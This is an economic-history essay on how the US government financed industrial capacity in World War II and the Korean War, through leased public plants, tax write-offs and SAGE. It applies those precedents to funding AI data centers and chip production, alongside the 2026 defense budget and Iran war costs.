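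### Why companies hesitated to build

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft a year. American companies had built about 30,000 planes of all kinds between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939. Manufacturers would need huge new plants, and they expected the orders to stop when the emergency ended. Some feared it would end without a war. Eugene Grace, who ran Bethlehem Steel, said new defense plants would have no commercial value, so "we are not warranted in spending our stockholders' money" on them.

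Cheap loans did not solve this. In June 1940 the government offered the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright money for an engine plant near Cincinnati. Under the terms described in American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government lender created during the Depression, would lend the whole cost of the plant at 3 percent and add $22 million in interest-free working capital. Curtiss-Wright would repay the plant loan only from engine sales to the armed forces, with $800 of each engine's price going toward the loan, and would end up owning the plant. Clifford Durr, a lawyer at the RFC, thought the terms absurdly generous. Curtiss-Wright still refused, because military orders might end before it had paid off the plant and because adding repayments to the engine price would have complicated its position under a legal cap on profits.

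Officials tried two other ways to attract private money. The first was the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, under which a company borrowed from a bank to build a plant and the government repaid the cost in 60 monthly installments. The paperwork was so burdensome that the armed forces approved only $342 million of plants this way, according to White. The second was a tax break that let companies write off defense plants at 20 percent a year instead of the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. Companies used it for about $6.5 billion of facilities, but it only shortened the period in which they could lose money, and the average project the War Department certified cost less than $300,000.

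Durr proposed that the government own the plants it paid for. The government would bear the risk that a plant became worthless in peacetime, while a private company would run the plant and bear the risk of running it badly. Congress passed a law allowing this in June 1940, although Senator Robert Taft warned that it would let the government enter any business it liked. In August the RFC set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, to carry out the plan.

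### The Packard lease, step by step

The corporation's first lease, in September 1940, was with the Packard Motor Car Company, which was to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines for Britain and the United States. White records the terms of the lease.

Packard bought up to $8 million of machinery on the corporation's behalf. Britain, which was to receive two engines for every one the United States received, contributed another $16 million. The $24 million was enough to equip Packard to build 800 engines a month.

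The corporation kept ownership of the machinery it had paid for, and Packard owed it $1,500 in rent for each engine delivered to the US government. At full output, Packard would deliver about 267 engines a month to the United States, so the corporation would collect $400,000 a month and recover the $8 million in 20 months. If the orders stopped, Packard would owe no further rent and have no loan to repay.

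Packard could include that $1,500 in the price of the engine, but it could not add any other charge for depreciation or use of the machines. The War Department therefore covered the rent when it bought the engines, and the corporation collected it as landlord, so the government was paying itself. This arrangement prevented Packard from charging for equipment it had never bought. In World War I, contractors had built the cost of new plants into their prices and then kept the plants.

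Packard had an option to buy all of the machinery, but it could not pick out only the best pieces. The price was the original cost plus 4 percent interest a year, minus either 10 percent depreciation a year or all the rent Packard had paid, whichever was smaller. After three years, with simple interest, subtracting depreciation gives a price of $6.6 million. If Packard had delivered only three months' worth of engines by then, it would have paid just $1.2 million in rent, and the price would have been $7.8 million. This rule stopped a company from producing little and then buying nearly unused machines at a discount.

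Some later leases charged only a nominal rent, while others set rent equal to depreciation so that a company in a public plant had no cost advantage over a rival that had built its own. The War Department or another agency chose the projects and sent requests to the corporation, which tried to approve them within 24 hours. In roughly 70 percent of cases the agency signed a "take-out agreement" (Henderson 1946, *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*), under which it paid a fixed share of the cost immediately and promised the rest if Congress later appropriated the money. These agreements let agencies stretch their construction funds up to two and a half times as far. At the end of 1945 the agencies still owed about $2 billion under them.

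### What the government built

According to White, the government directly financed two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion spent on industrial facilities during the war, compared with about a tenth of $6 billion in World War I. It also supported private investment through the tax break, which covered a sum equal to more than three-quarters of the privately financed third.

The Defense Plant Corporation authorized $8.97 billion of projects by the end of 1945, about half of all federal money for industrial expansion and a little over a third of the national total. The government as a whole accounted for two-thirds of the total, according to White's figures, though American Affairs mistakenly credits the corporation alone with that share. The corporation had about 2,300 plants, and about half the money went directly or indirectly to aviation, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*.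 One engine plant in Chicago cost $176 million and had its own steel forge and aluminum foundry.

| Industry | Authorized by the corporation ($ billions) | Share of US production in its plants |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, engines and parts | 3.21 | 71% |
| Aluminum and magnesium | 1.29 | 58% of aluminum, 90% of magnesium |
| Steel and pig iron | 1.15 | – |
| Synthetic rubber | 1.06 | 96% |

The amounts are from Henderson, and the production shares are from American Affairs. These four groups received three-quarters of the money. Machinery and equipment accounted for 65 percent of the total and buildings and land for 35 percent, the same split as in Alphabet's latest quarter.

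Authorizations for new plants peaked just after the United States entered the war. By the end of 1941, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and its subsidiaries had authorized $2.1 billion of construction and equipment. They authorized another $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 1942 and $1.6 billion in the second, after which the pace fell quickly. Wartime investment of this kind is heavily concentrated at the start because a plant approved late may not produce anything before the fighting ends.

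Aluminum capacity expanded too late to prevent shortages, which disrupted aircraft production through much of 1942. Alcoa had been the country's only producer of raw aluminum, and as late as 1940 planners relied on its assurances that capacity was sufficient. They later found they would be short by at least 600 million pounds. The corporation's staff had a deal ready with a newcomer, Reynolds Metals, when Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, took over the talks and negotiated with Alcoa's chairman himself. Alcoa got the right to build the whole expansion, a 15 percent share of the net profits from the government's plants and protection against losses. Less than 10 percent of the new capacity was ready at the time of Pearl Harbor, but capacity grew nearly eightfold by 1943.

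The corporation also guaranteed purchases of machine tools that it did not need to own itself. Toolmakers were afraid to expand, so it ordered machines from them in advance, paid 30 percent up front and canceled each order once a manufacturer bought the machine. It committed about $1.9 billion this way but had to keep only a tiny fraction of the tools. The program covered nearly half of the machine tools made in the United States from 1941 to 1945.

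In moving quickly, the corporation neglected financial controls. Postwar auditors found an "excessive disregard of cost" and complained that the corporation had not supervised its tenants closely. Its bookkeeping was so poor that nobody ever established how much it had invested in each plant.

### Did public money replace private investment?

Official statistics long understated this expansion because figures on private capital covered what companies owned and left out nearly all the plants that the government had paid for and companies operated. Robert J. Gordon estimated in his 1969 paper "$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid" that the missing investment from 1940 to 1965 came to $45 billion in 1958 prices, about five-eighths of it from 1940 to 1945. The omission helped explain how industry had produced so much during the war with apparently little more capital than in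 the late 1920s.

Field estimates from Gordon's figures that the public plants added 8 percent to the capital that manufacturers owned in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944. Public money for manufacturing therefore very probably exceeded what peacetime investment would have brought, especially for aircraft and synthetic rubber.

Government spending on factories did not make up for the fall in private investment across the whole economy. Private fixed investment would have totaled $72 billion from 1942 through 1945 if it had stayed at its 1941 level, but it totaled only $35 billion. The government paid for about $17 billion of industrial facilities, some of it before 1942, which was less than half of the $37 billion gap. The comparison is rough, since much of the lost private investment was in housing and shops that the government did not intend to replace.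 But it matters for AI because a government can more than replace lost investment in one favored industry without replacing it in the rest of the economy.

### Selling the plants

When the war ended, the government owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity through the Defense Plant Corporation. Many of the companies leasing its plants had options to buy them. The corporation offered no such option on about a quarter of its investment, including the rubber, magnesium and aluminum-smelting plants and its largest project, a steel mill in Utah. Sometimes it wanted to leave the government free to decide the industry's future, and sometimes the tenant did not want to buy.

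Selling the plants took years. By September 1947 the agency in charge of surplus property had received plants valued at $4.6 billion, almost all of them from the corporation, and had sold $1.6 billion worth. The government kept the right to take back $350 million worth of the plants it sold. The RFC had earlier sold about another $500 million worth. Two years after the war, the government had therefore sold only about two-fifths of this property by value.

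Location and specialization made many plants hard to sell. The government had spent $100 million on Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford built more than 8,000 bombers. When Ford announced that it had no postwar use for the plant, TIME, in *For Sale or Lease*, expected it to sell at "a knockdown price." Henry Ford II called the plant "as expendable as a battleship." The prevailing opinion in 1946 was that about two-thirds of the government's war plants would not suit peacetime production. Economists still disagree over whether the buyers got bargains, because many of them had to spend heavily on refitting before making civilian goods.

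### What carries over to data centers

The same kind of lease could easily be used in a war today. A public corporation could buy servers and buildings, keep title to them, and let Amazon or Microsoft run them with an option to buy after the war. The Department of Defense still uses government-owned plants that contractors operate. The lease would be most useful if a war closed the bond and stock markets, because the government could then supply the money that companies had planned to raise from investors. In 2026, that money is at most about a fifth of their capital spending if sales hold up.

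Doubt about peacetime demand led Durr to the lease, but there is much less doubt about demand for data centers. Companies are already building them as fast as they can, and after a war a cloud provider could probably use a government data center with far less refitting than a bomber plant needed. If tenants expected to want the buildings afterward, the government could charge more rent and recover more of its money. But demand for AI could fall short of expectations, and a large surplus of public data centers would then depress prices for everyone.

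Servers would keep much less of their value by the time of a sale than wartime machine tools did. Packard's formula wrote off 10 percent of the machinery's cost each year, or 40 percent over a four-year war. A server with a six-year life would lose two-thirds of its value in that time on a straight-line schedule. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of the spending, so a government that hoped to get its money back would have to collect much of it as rent during the war.

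Money cannot buy chips that nobody is making, just as it could not buy aluminum in 1941 from plants that did not yet exist. If a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips, the closest precedent would be synthetic rubber. Japan's conquests cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, and the government paid for 51 plants that created a new domestic industry. The equivalent today would be chip factories, and a program that paid only for data centers would leave the buildings without enough servers. Advance orders like those for machine tools could also persuade chipmakers outside Taiwan to expand, at little public cost if commercial buyers later took the chips. In each case the government would depend on the few companies that know how to make chips, as it did on Alcoa for aluminum, and they could demand favorable terms.

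The spare capacity of 1940 would be hardest to reproduce. The government could put millions of unemployed people and many idle machines to work before it had to take resources from civilians. AI companies in 2026 are already waiting for finished data-center capacity. Public finances are also tighter. Debt held by the public was 44 percent of GDP in 1940, and the *Introduction to the Historical Tables* puts it at 97 percent in 2023. A wartime AI program would have to compete with shipyards and missile plants for electricians, power equipment and borrowed money from the start.

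## The Korean War: a fast increase without total mobilization

US national defense spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to about 14 percent in fiscal 1953. This 9 percentage point increase was a quarter the size of the one in World War II, but the government achieved it without rationing food or banning car production. Unemployment was only about 5 percent in 1950, so there was no large reserve of idle workers, and the government had to compete for labor and materials that civilians were already using, as it would today.

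The Korean War is a more plausible benchmark than World War II for many future wars, including a limited war with China. The United States confined the fighting to one peninsula and spent much of the new money on forces meant to deter the Soviet Union. Soldiers and civilian employees of the Department of Defense grew from 3.4 percent of the labor force in fiscal 1950 to 7.5 percent in fiscal 1952, according to the department's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024). They had made up 22.2 percent in 1945. But the Korean War is a guide only to the defense budget, not to how much private investment a war over Taiwan would remove, because the Korean war zone contained no supplier as important as TSMC and American business investment kept growing.

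### NSC-68 and the supplemental appropriations

The government had a plan for rearmament before the war but no money for it. In April 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, officials finished NSC-68, a secret policy paper recommending a large expansion of conventional and nuclear forces. They did not include a cost estimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, but everyone understood that the cost would be high. One estimate was about $50 billion, at a time when the country was spending about $13 billion a year on defense. President Truman wanted to rein in defense spending, and the plan would have forced a choice between higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Truman had not formally approved the plan when North Korea invaded the South on June 25, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*.

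Fiscal 1951 began six days after the invasion, when Congress was already working on a bill with $13.5 billion for the armed forces. On August 1, in a letter published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman asked for another $4 billion in military aid to other countries. The House Appropriations Committee soon approved that sum along with $11.6 billion for American planes, ships and troops. Time reported that George Mahon, the Texas congressman presenting the request, warned colleagues that they had only begun to spend the people's money. On December 1, days after China's army had driven back the United Nations forces in Korea, Truman requested a further $16.8 billion in a message published by the Truman Library (1950). By the end of the fiscal year, the Department of Defense had received $47.5 billion, three and a half times the amount in the original bill.

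The table compares the Department of Defense's budget authority with its outlays. The last two columns cover all national defense, including nuclear weapons work, and their dollar figures come from the Government Printing Office's *Outlays by Superfunction and Function*. The other figures come from the department, except the shares of GDP in the third column, which are calculated from the GDP implied by the outlay figures.

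| Fiscal year | Department budget authority ($ billions) | % of GDP | Department outlays ($ billions) | % of GDP | National defense outlays ($ billions) | % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 14.1 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| 1951 | 47.5 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 6.0 | 23.6 | 7.2 |
| 1952 | 60.2 | 16.8 | 38.7 | 10.8 | 46.1 | 12.9 |
| 1953 | 48.6 | 12.7 | 43.4 | 11.4 | 52.8 | 13.8 |
| 1954 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 40.1 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 12.7 |

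The Government Printing Office puts the 1953 peak at 14.2 percent of GDP because it uses older GDP estimates. Either way, annual spending at the peak was close to the $50 billion estimate for NSC-68.

### How long the money took to arrive

Defense budget authority peaked at nearly 17 percent of GDP in fiscal 1952, and the Defense Department's outlays peaked a year later at 11.4 percent. In the first year of the war, the department received $47.5 billion in budget authority and paid out $19.6 billion, some of it for orders placed before the war.

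Outlays lagged behind the authority Congress granted. If payments were steady within each year, cumulative outlays from July 1950 reached the $47.5 billion granted for fiscal 1951 in about March 1952, nearly nine months after that fiscal year ended. They reached the total granted through fiscal 1952 in August 1953, 14 months after that year ended. For the total granted through fiscal 1953, the lag was 17 months. When that year ended, four weeks before the armistice, the department had paid out $102 billion of the $156 billion Congress had provided since the war began.

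The delay between appropriation and spending was worst for equipment. For fiscal 1951, Congress provided about $26 billion for procurement, research and construction, but the department spent less than $5 billion on investment that year, excluding wages. Investment made up only a quarter of the first year's increase in outlays, and the rest went mostly to pay and operations. By fiscal 1953, investment accounted for more than half of the increase since 1950.

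In *Letter to the Speaker Transmitting the Budget for the Military Functions*, Truman (1951) requested about $60.7 billion for fiscal 1952, but he expected the Defense Department to spend only $39.5 billion that year (Truman Library, 1951). Actual spending came within $1 billion of that forecast.

A wartime AI program could move faster if the government took over orders for servers that factories were already making. If it first had to pay for new chip factories, the Korean record suggests that most of the money Congress approved would still be unspent a year later.

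### Fighting in Korea and rearming against the Soviet Union

Truman's requests combined the two purposes. The December 1950 request covered both the fighting in Korea and "the size and readiness of our armed forces" in case of action elsewhere. The $4 billion in foreign military aid was easier to classify because Time described it as a program for Europe.

The drop in spending after the fighting stopped is one way to estimate how much of the increase was for Korea. National defense outlays rose by $39.1 billion between fiscal 1950 and fiscal 1953, then fell by $10.1 billion over the next two years, which suggests that about a quarter of the increase was for Korea. As a share of GDP, defense spending rose by 8.9 percentage points and had fallen by 4.1 points by fiscal 1956, which would put Korea's part at nearly half. The estimates differ because the economy kept growing while the defense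 budget shrank.

Korea therefore probably accounted for between a quarter and a half of the increase at its peak, and the wider buildup accounted for the rest. The estimate is rough. Some of the later drop in spending came from finishing one-time purchases for the forces facing the Soviet Union, which makes Korea's share look too large. But the Pentagon may have spent some of the money freed by the armistice on the wider buildup, which would make Korea's share look too small.

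In a future war, AI infrastructure would be more likely to get money from a long-term buildup than from the budget for the fighting. That budget has to cover the ammunition and fuel commanders need within weeks, while a government preparing for a decade of rivalry has time to wait for a data center.

### Paying with taxes

Congress raised taxes three times between September 1950 and October 1951. Truman wanted a balanced budget because high defense spending might last for years, according to his budget message for fiscal 1952 (American Presidency Project). The average tax rate on capital income rose to nearly 63 percent. The government ran a surplus in fiscal 1951, and its deficit in fiscal 1953 was less than 2 percent of GDP, compared with 30 percent in 1943.

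Lower spending on other programs also helped. Government Printing Office figures show that federal spending outside defense fell from $28.8 billion in fiscal 1950 to $21.9 billion in fiscal 1951, which offset 70 percent of that year's rise in defense outlays. Veterans' benefits dropped by $3.3 billion, farm spending by $2.4 billion and international programs by $1 billion. Benefits for World War II veterans were already winding down, and strong wartime demand for crops reduced the need for farm support. Much of the drop was therefore probably good timing, and a government today could not count on similar savings.

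By early 1952 the budget was under more strain, and the administration expected a deficit of $14.4 billion for fiscal 1953 unless Congress passed new taxes, according to that year's *Budget in Brief*. Congress did not pass another large tax increase, but the actual deficit was less than half the forecast, partly because the armed forces spent their money more slowly than planned.

Ohanian (1997), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of War Finance in the United States*, compared this policy with the heavy borrowing of World War II. Ohanian swapped the two policies in a model of the economy where taxes affect how much people work and invest. In one experiment, the government paid for World War II almost entirely with current taxes, as Truman did for Korea. In the other, it paid for Korea mainly with debt, as Roosevelt did for World War II. The main result was that paying for World War II the way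 Truman paid for Korea would have made output and welfare during World War II much lower than they were.

The economic damage from a tax grows faster than its rate. By a common rule of thumb, doubling a tax rate roughly quadruples the damage. Relying on taxes should therefore do much less damage in a war that costs 9 points of GDP than in one that costs 35. Paying for a huge war from current income requires extreme rates for a few years, just when the country most needs people to work and companies to build, while borrowing spreads the cost over decades of slightly higher taxes. Truman's method was workable because the war was limited, and a government facing a much larger conflict would have good reason to borrow.

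How the government finances military spending also affects private AI investment. High taxes on profits would reduce the cash that technology companies use to pay for most of their data centers. Government borrowing would leave them that cash but could raise the interest rates on their bonds.

### Controls and the Defense Production Act

Prices jumped long before most of the defense money was spent, because consumers and businesses remembered the shortages of World War II and rushed to buy. Consumer prices rose about 7 percent between June 1950 and January 1951, although defense outlays for that fiscal year were only about 2 percentage points of GDP higher than the year before. Chip buyers would probably react the same way at the first sign of a blockade of Taiwan, raising chip prices before any government program had placed an order.

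Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, trace it to the War Powers Acts of World War II. The law let the president decide who received scarce materials and require companies to fill defense orders before civilian ones. Bell, in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, adds that the president could also requisition equipment. The law also allowed government loans and purchase commitments to expand production, and controls on prices, wages and credit.

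The administration first relied mostly on voluntary restraint, then froze most prices and wages in January 1951. One agency then decided which prices could rise, and another limited pay increases. Credit controls required larger down payments. A car buyer, for example, had to put down a third of the price and repay the loan within a short period. This reduced demand for cars and houses without rationing them, and so reduced demand for steel. Inflation slowed soon after the freeze, but the controls were only part of the reason. Taxes had also gone up, the buying panic had faded, and in March 1951 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury agreed to end the wartime policy of holding down interest rates on government bonds. The government lifted the price and wage controls in early 1953.

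Military orders still displaced some civilian production. Time's *Marching Orders* reported that in the summer of 1950 the electronics industry learned of a coming $500 million order for radar and other parts that would force it to make fewer televisions and radios. Aircraft makers had to cancel vacations. The Army asked General Motors' Cadillac division to build tanks, and Cadillac could use a Cleveland bomber factory that had been idle since World War II instead of converting its car plants. There is no comparable stock of empty data centers or unused chip plants now.

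### Five-year tax write-offs

The government relied mainly on private companies to own the new industrial capacity, unlike in World War II, when the Defense Plant Corporation bought factories on a large scale. In September 1950, Congress encouraged them by reviving the wartime five-year tax write-off for defense plants. *Executive Order 10172* (Truman Library) put the chairman of the National Security Resources Board in charge of certifying which plants qualified.

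Officials estimated how much of a product the country would need in a full mobilization, including a bare minimum for civilians. If they expected supply to fall short, they announced an expansion goal, and companies could apply for certificates for projects that would help meet it. During the Korean buildup, more than 200 of these goals were open. Each certificate covered only part of a project's cost, usually 50 to 90 percent.

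Suppose a company built a $100 million plant with a normal tax life of 20 years and received a certificate for 60 percent of the cost. Without the certificate, it would deduct $5 million a year. With it, the company could deduct $14 million a year for the first five years, made up of $12 million for the certified part and $2 million for the rest. At the 52 percent corporate tax rate of the mid-1950s, the extra $9 million of deductions would save it about $4.7 million in taxes each year. For the next 15 years it could deduct only $2 million a year, so its taxes would be about $1.6 million a year higher than without the certificate. Total tax over the 20 years would be the same, but the company would in effect receive an interest-free loan from the Treasury, worth about $7.6 million at an interest rate of 5 percent.

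The government issued almost 22,000 certificates between November 1950 and March 1957, according to testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *Rapid Amortization of Emergency Facilities* (1957). They covered projects costing almost $39 billion, of which almost $23 billion qualified for the five-year write-off. The projects averaged about $6 billion a year, or roughly 1.5 percent of GDP, close to the AI portion of the four technology companies' spending in 2026.

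Treasury Secretary George Humphrey told the committee that the certificates issued through 1956 had probably delayed more than $5 billion in tax revenue. He estimated that the government would pay roughly $3 billion in interest because of the delay. That interest is about 8 cents per dollar of plant, close to the subsidy in the example. The program was cheap if it caused companies to build the plants. If they would have built three-quarters of them anyway, the cost was about 31 cents per additional dollar of investment.

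Critics thought much of the money had rewarded companies for ordinary growth. By the end of 1955, about half of the certified cost had gone to primary metals, railroads and utilities. Humphrey accepted the case for the tax break on plants with little use outside a war, such as shell-loading plants, because private investors would otherwise avoid them. That case did not apply to general-purpose capacity, which a growing economy would soon need anyway. Humphrey also complained that the tax break gave some companies an unfair advantage over competitors.

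Senator Harry Byrd, the committee's chairman, objected that officials had just granted the Idaho Power Company a $65 million write-off for dams it had started building six months earlier. He thought a regulated utility with guaranteed profits did not need an incentive, and this one had already shown that it would build without one. Humphrey, who learned of the decision from a newspaper, left the official who had approved it to defend it. Byrd also pointed out that about $7 billion of the write-offs, nearly a third of the total, came after the war had ended.

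The Idaho dams are a strong argument against that certificate, but we can't tell from them how many of the other 22,000 projects would have gone ahead without one. Humphrey conceded that the program had helped the defense effort "very materially," and the Defense Department wanted to keep it as an alternative to spending public money on factories. In a market as busy as AI, however, the government would find it hard to avoid subsidizing investment that companies had already planned. The tax break would also add little for servers, because a 2025 law already lets American companies deduct their full cost in the first year.

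### SAGE: air defense and frontier computing

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) shows how a military buildup can pay for advanced computing. Its network of computers tracked aircraft across North America and helped the Air Force direct interceptors toward Soviet bombers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed SAGE, traces the project to September 1949, when an American plane collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. George Valley, an Air Force adviser, organized a committee to study air defense. Jay Forrester of MIT then persuaded him that the university's Whirlwind computer could process radar data as it arrived, according to MITRE, a nonprofit that worked on the system.

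Work on SAGE began in 1951, and the system was complete in 1963. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) puts the cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars, while the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts it at more than $10 billion. Counts of the sites range from 22 to 27. Each command center weighed 250 tons, contained more than 49,000 vacuum tubes and drew three megawatts, so 22 of them would have drawn 66 megawatts.

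IBM, which built the computers, counts 56 machines at $30 million each, or about $1.7 billion in total. That is a fifth of the lower estimate for the whole system. A military AI budget could divide similarly, with much of the money going to sensors, communications and weapons instead of computing power.

SAGE mattered a great deal to the young computer industry. Noble reports in *IBM Research Center* that during the 1950s more than half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing came from Air Force contracts, mostly for SAGE. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on the project. SAGE also brought magnetic-core memory into practical use, and its software, at about a million instructions, was larger than any written before.

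SAGE was small relative to the whole economy, though. Its $8 billion, spread over 12 years, averaged roughly 0.15 percent of mid-1950s GDP a year. The same share of GDP in 2026 would be about $50 billion, and the four technology companies spend more than ten times that on AI. The Air Force could dominate computing in the 1950s because private demand was tiny, but spending the same share of GDP now would make the government only a medium-sized customer.

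SAGE also came far too late for the Korean War. It became fully operational ten years after the armistice, and by then missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, which made its value questionable, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. Some sites still ran until 1982. Cloud companies can build data centers much faster than the Air Force built SAGE, but a government program designed for one military purpose could also finish after the need had changed.

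### What remained after 1953

Truman had hoped that federal spending could come down after fiscal 1954, once most of the planned military expansion was complete, but it began to fall a year earlier. The Defense Department's budget authority had already declined in fiscal 1953, before the war ended, and it reached a low of $30.4 billion in fiscal 1955. Outlays fell more gradually because the department was still paying for earlier orders, and they exceeded new authority every year from fiscal 1954 through fiscal 1958.

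Defense spending never returned to its prewar level. In fiscal 1956 national defense outlays were $42.5 billion, about three times the 1950 figure, and they stayed between 9 and 10 percent of GDP through the end of the decade. After World War II, defense fell from 37 percent of GDP to about 4 percent within three years.

Procurement authority fell by more than three-quarters between fiscal 1952 and fiscal 1955, but research spending did not fall. The Defense Department's budget authority for research and development rose from $0.6 billion in fiscal 1950 to $2.2 billion in fiscal 1953 and $4.2 billion in fiscal 1957. If a future buildup followed this pattern, AI projects in the research budget would keep their funding for longer after the war than those funded through procurement. That would make a large difference to a government that had to replace its servers every six years.

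## The current defense budget and the 2026 Iran war

The national defense budget for fiscal 2026 is $1,058 billion, or about 3.3 percent of GDP. The United States has been fighting Iran on and off since late February 2026, but by early December Congress had not approved any extra money for the war. President Trump wants $1,504 billion for fiscal 2027 and will probably get much less. Since January, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have raised their capital spending plans for 2026 by about $90 billion, nearly twice the Pentagon's estimate of what the war has cost.

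### How the budget passed $1 trillion

A one-time law pushed the fiscal 2026 defense budget from its regular level of about $900 billion to over $1 trillion. Congress approved $901 billion for the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth pushes Congress for massive defense budget boost for Pentagon*. The rest of the $1,058 billion total is about what defense received from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a July 2025 reconciliation law. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that law's defense money at roughly $157 billion and notes that the Pentagon can commit it as late as fiscal 2029.

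The administration structured its larger fiscal 2027 request the same way, asking for $1,154 billion in ordinary discretionary money and $350 billion through reconciliation. Ordinary spending bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats usually want more domestic spending in return for more defense spending. Reconciliation would let Republicans raise the defense budget without agreeing to more domestic spending.

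With the extra money the White House wants for the Iran war, the fiscal 2027 defense budget would be the largest since World War II, adjusted for inflation, according to Brookings' *The FY 2027 defense budget* (2026). It would be much less unusual as a share of the economy, since the full request plus the war money comes to about 4.8 percent of 2026 GDP, roughly a third of the Korean War peak.

### What Congress has done with the request

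Most of the regular defense funding has met little resistance in the House. The House Appropriations Committee approved its $1.072 trillion defense bill on June 24, 34 to 27. The committee's Democrats calculate that the bill provides $234 billion more than the year before, an increase of about 28 percent, while Republicans cut domestic programs by almost $13 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had a draft of its own version by mid-November. Senate Democrats have already blocked the year's defense authorization bill, which sets policy and recommends funding levels but provides no money. They objected to the war and the size of the budget.

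The $350 billion request has fared much worse. Both chambers must agree on a budget resolution before Congress can use reconciliation. The resolution the House passed in July allowed only $60 billion for defense. The Senate's draft had the same figure, but Senate leaders put off a vote. Some Republicans thought $60 billion was too little for defense, others wanted spending cuts to offset it, and others feared losing seats over it. Republicans then lost heavily in the midterm elections, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* predicted that a Democratic majority in either chamber would certainly block a reconciliation bill.

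In November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. He expected the final total to be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). The table compares that estimate with other possible outcomes, measured against 2026 GDP.

| Possible outcome for fiscal 2027 | National defense ($ billions) | Change from fiscal 2026 ($ billions) | Change in points of GDP |
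|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 1,504 | +446 | +1.4 |
| Ordinary request plus $60 billion through reconciliation | 1,214 | +156 | +0.5 |
| Ordinary request only | 1,154 | +96 | +0.3 |
| Coons's estimate | about 1,000 | –58 | –0.2 |
| Ordinary funding frozen all year | about 901 | –157 | –0.5 |

If Coons is right, the regular budget would grow by about a tenth, but the total would fall slightly because nothing would replace the one-time money from the 2025 law. The Pentagon could partly offset the drop with any of that money it has not yet committed.

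The last row of the table shows the department's funding for now. At the start of September, Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that freezes funding at the previous year's level. It expires on December 11, according to *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026). Under a continuing resolution, the Pentagon cannot start new programs or raise production rates unless Congress grants an exception. The White House wants a $5 billion exception for Golden Dome, its planned missile-defense shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

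The department began 21 of the last 27 fiscal years under a stopgap or in a government shutdown, according to CSIS. A military program to build data centers would face the same obstacle if it started in October, although Congress would presumably grant exceptions quickly in a major war.

### The December negotiations

On December 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a defense conference in California that $1.5 trillion was "a bare minimum." According to Raw Story's *Trump undercut by own Pentagon after eye-popping price tag revealed* (2026), the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, told the same conference that rebuilding stocks of critical munitions would cost $45 billion over fiscal 2026 and 2027. That is about 0.14 percent of GDP.

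Congress is negotiating over sums of that size. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine have drafted a ban on using new money for force against Iran until Congress authorizes the war. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Democrats would in return accept billions of dollars for weapons stocks in another stopgap funding bill. That money might cover only defensive weapons such as interceptors. On December 6, Political Wire's *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior Republicans were in serious talks about limits on the war in exchange for "tens of billions" for the Pentagon. Rosa DeLauro, the Democrat who will probably lead the House Appropriations Committee next year, wants the next stopgap to run until mid-March, nearly halfway through the fiscal year.

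### What the Iran war has cost

The war began with 39 days of intense combat, which ended in a ceasefire on April 7. Fighting had resumed by September, and the US Navy is blockading Iranian shipping. The Pentagon has raised its cost estimate at every update.

| Date in 2026 | Pentagon estimate of cost so far ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| First six days | 11.3 |
| Late April | 25 |
| May 12 | 29 |
| July 21 | 37.5 |
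| October 28 | over 47 |
| November 13 | 48.3 |

The May figure comes from *Pentagon Estimate for Iran War Cost Rises to $29 Billion* (Rosenberg, 2026), the October figure from *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (Stewart, 2026), and the latest from *Pentagon's latest Iran war cost estimate missing important details* (JC Post, 2026). Some of the increase comes from better estimates of repair and replacement costs rather than from new fighting.

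None of these figures includes damage to American bases. Hurst told Congress in May that the Pentagon did not yet know which bases it would rebuild or how much its allies would pay. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, written during the ceasefire, used satellite photographs to estimate the damage at $4.0–9.4 billion. Adding that to the November figure gives $52–58 billion, and the total would be higher if the later attacks did much damage. Even $58 billion is less than 0.2 percent of GDP.

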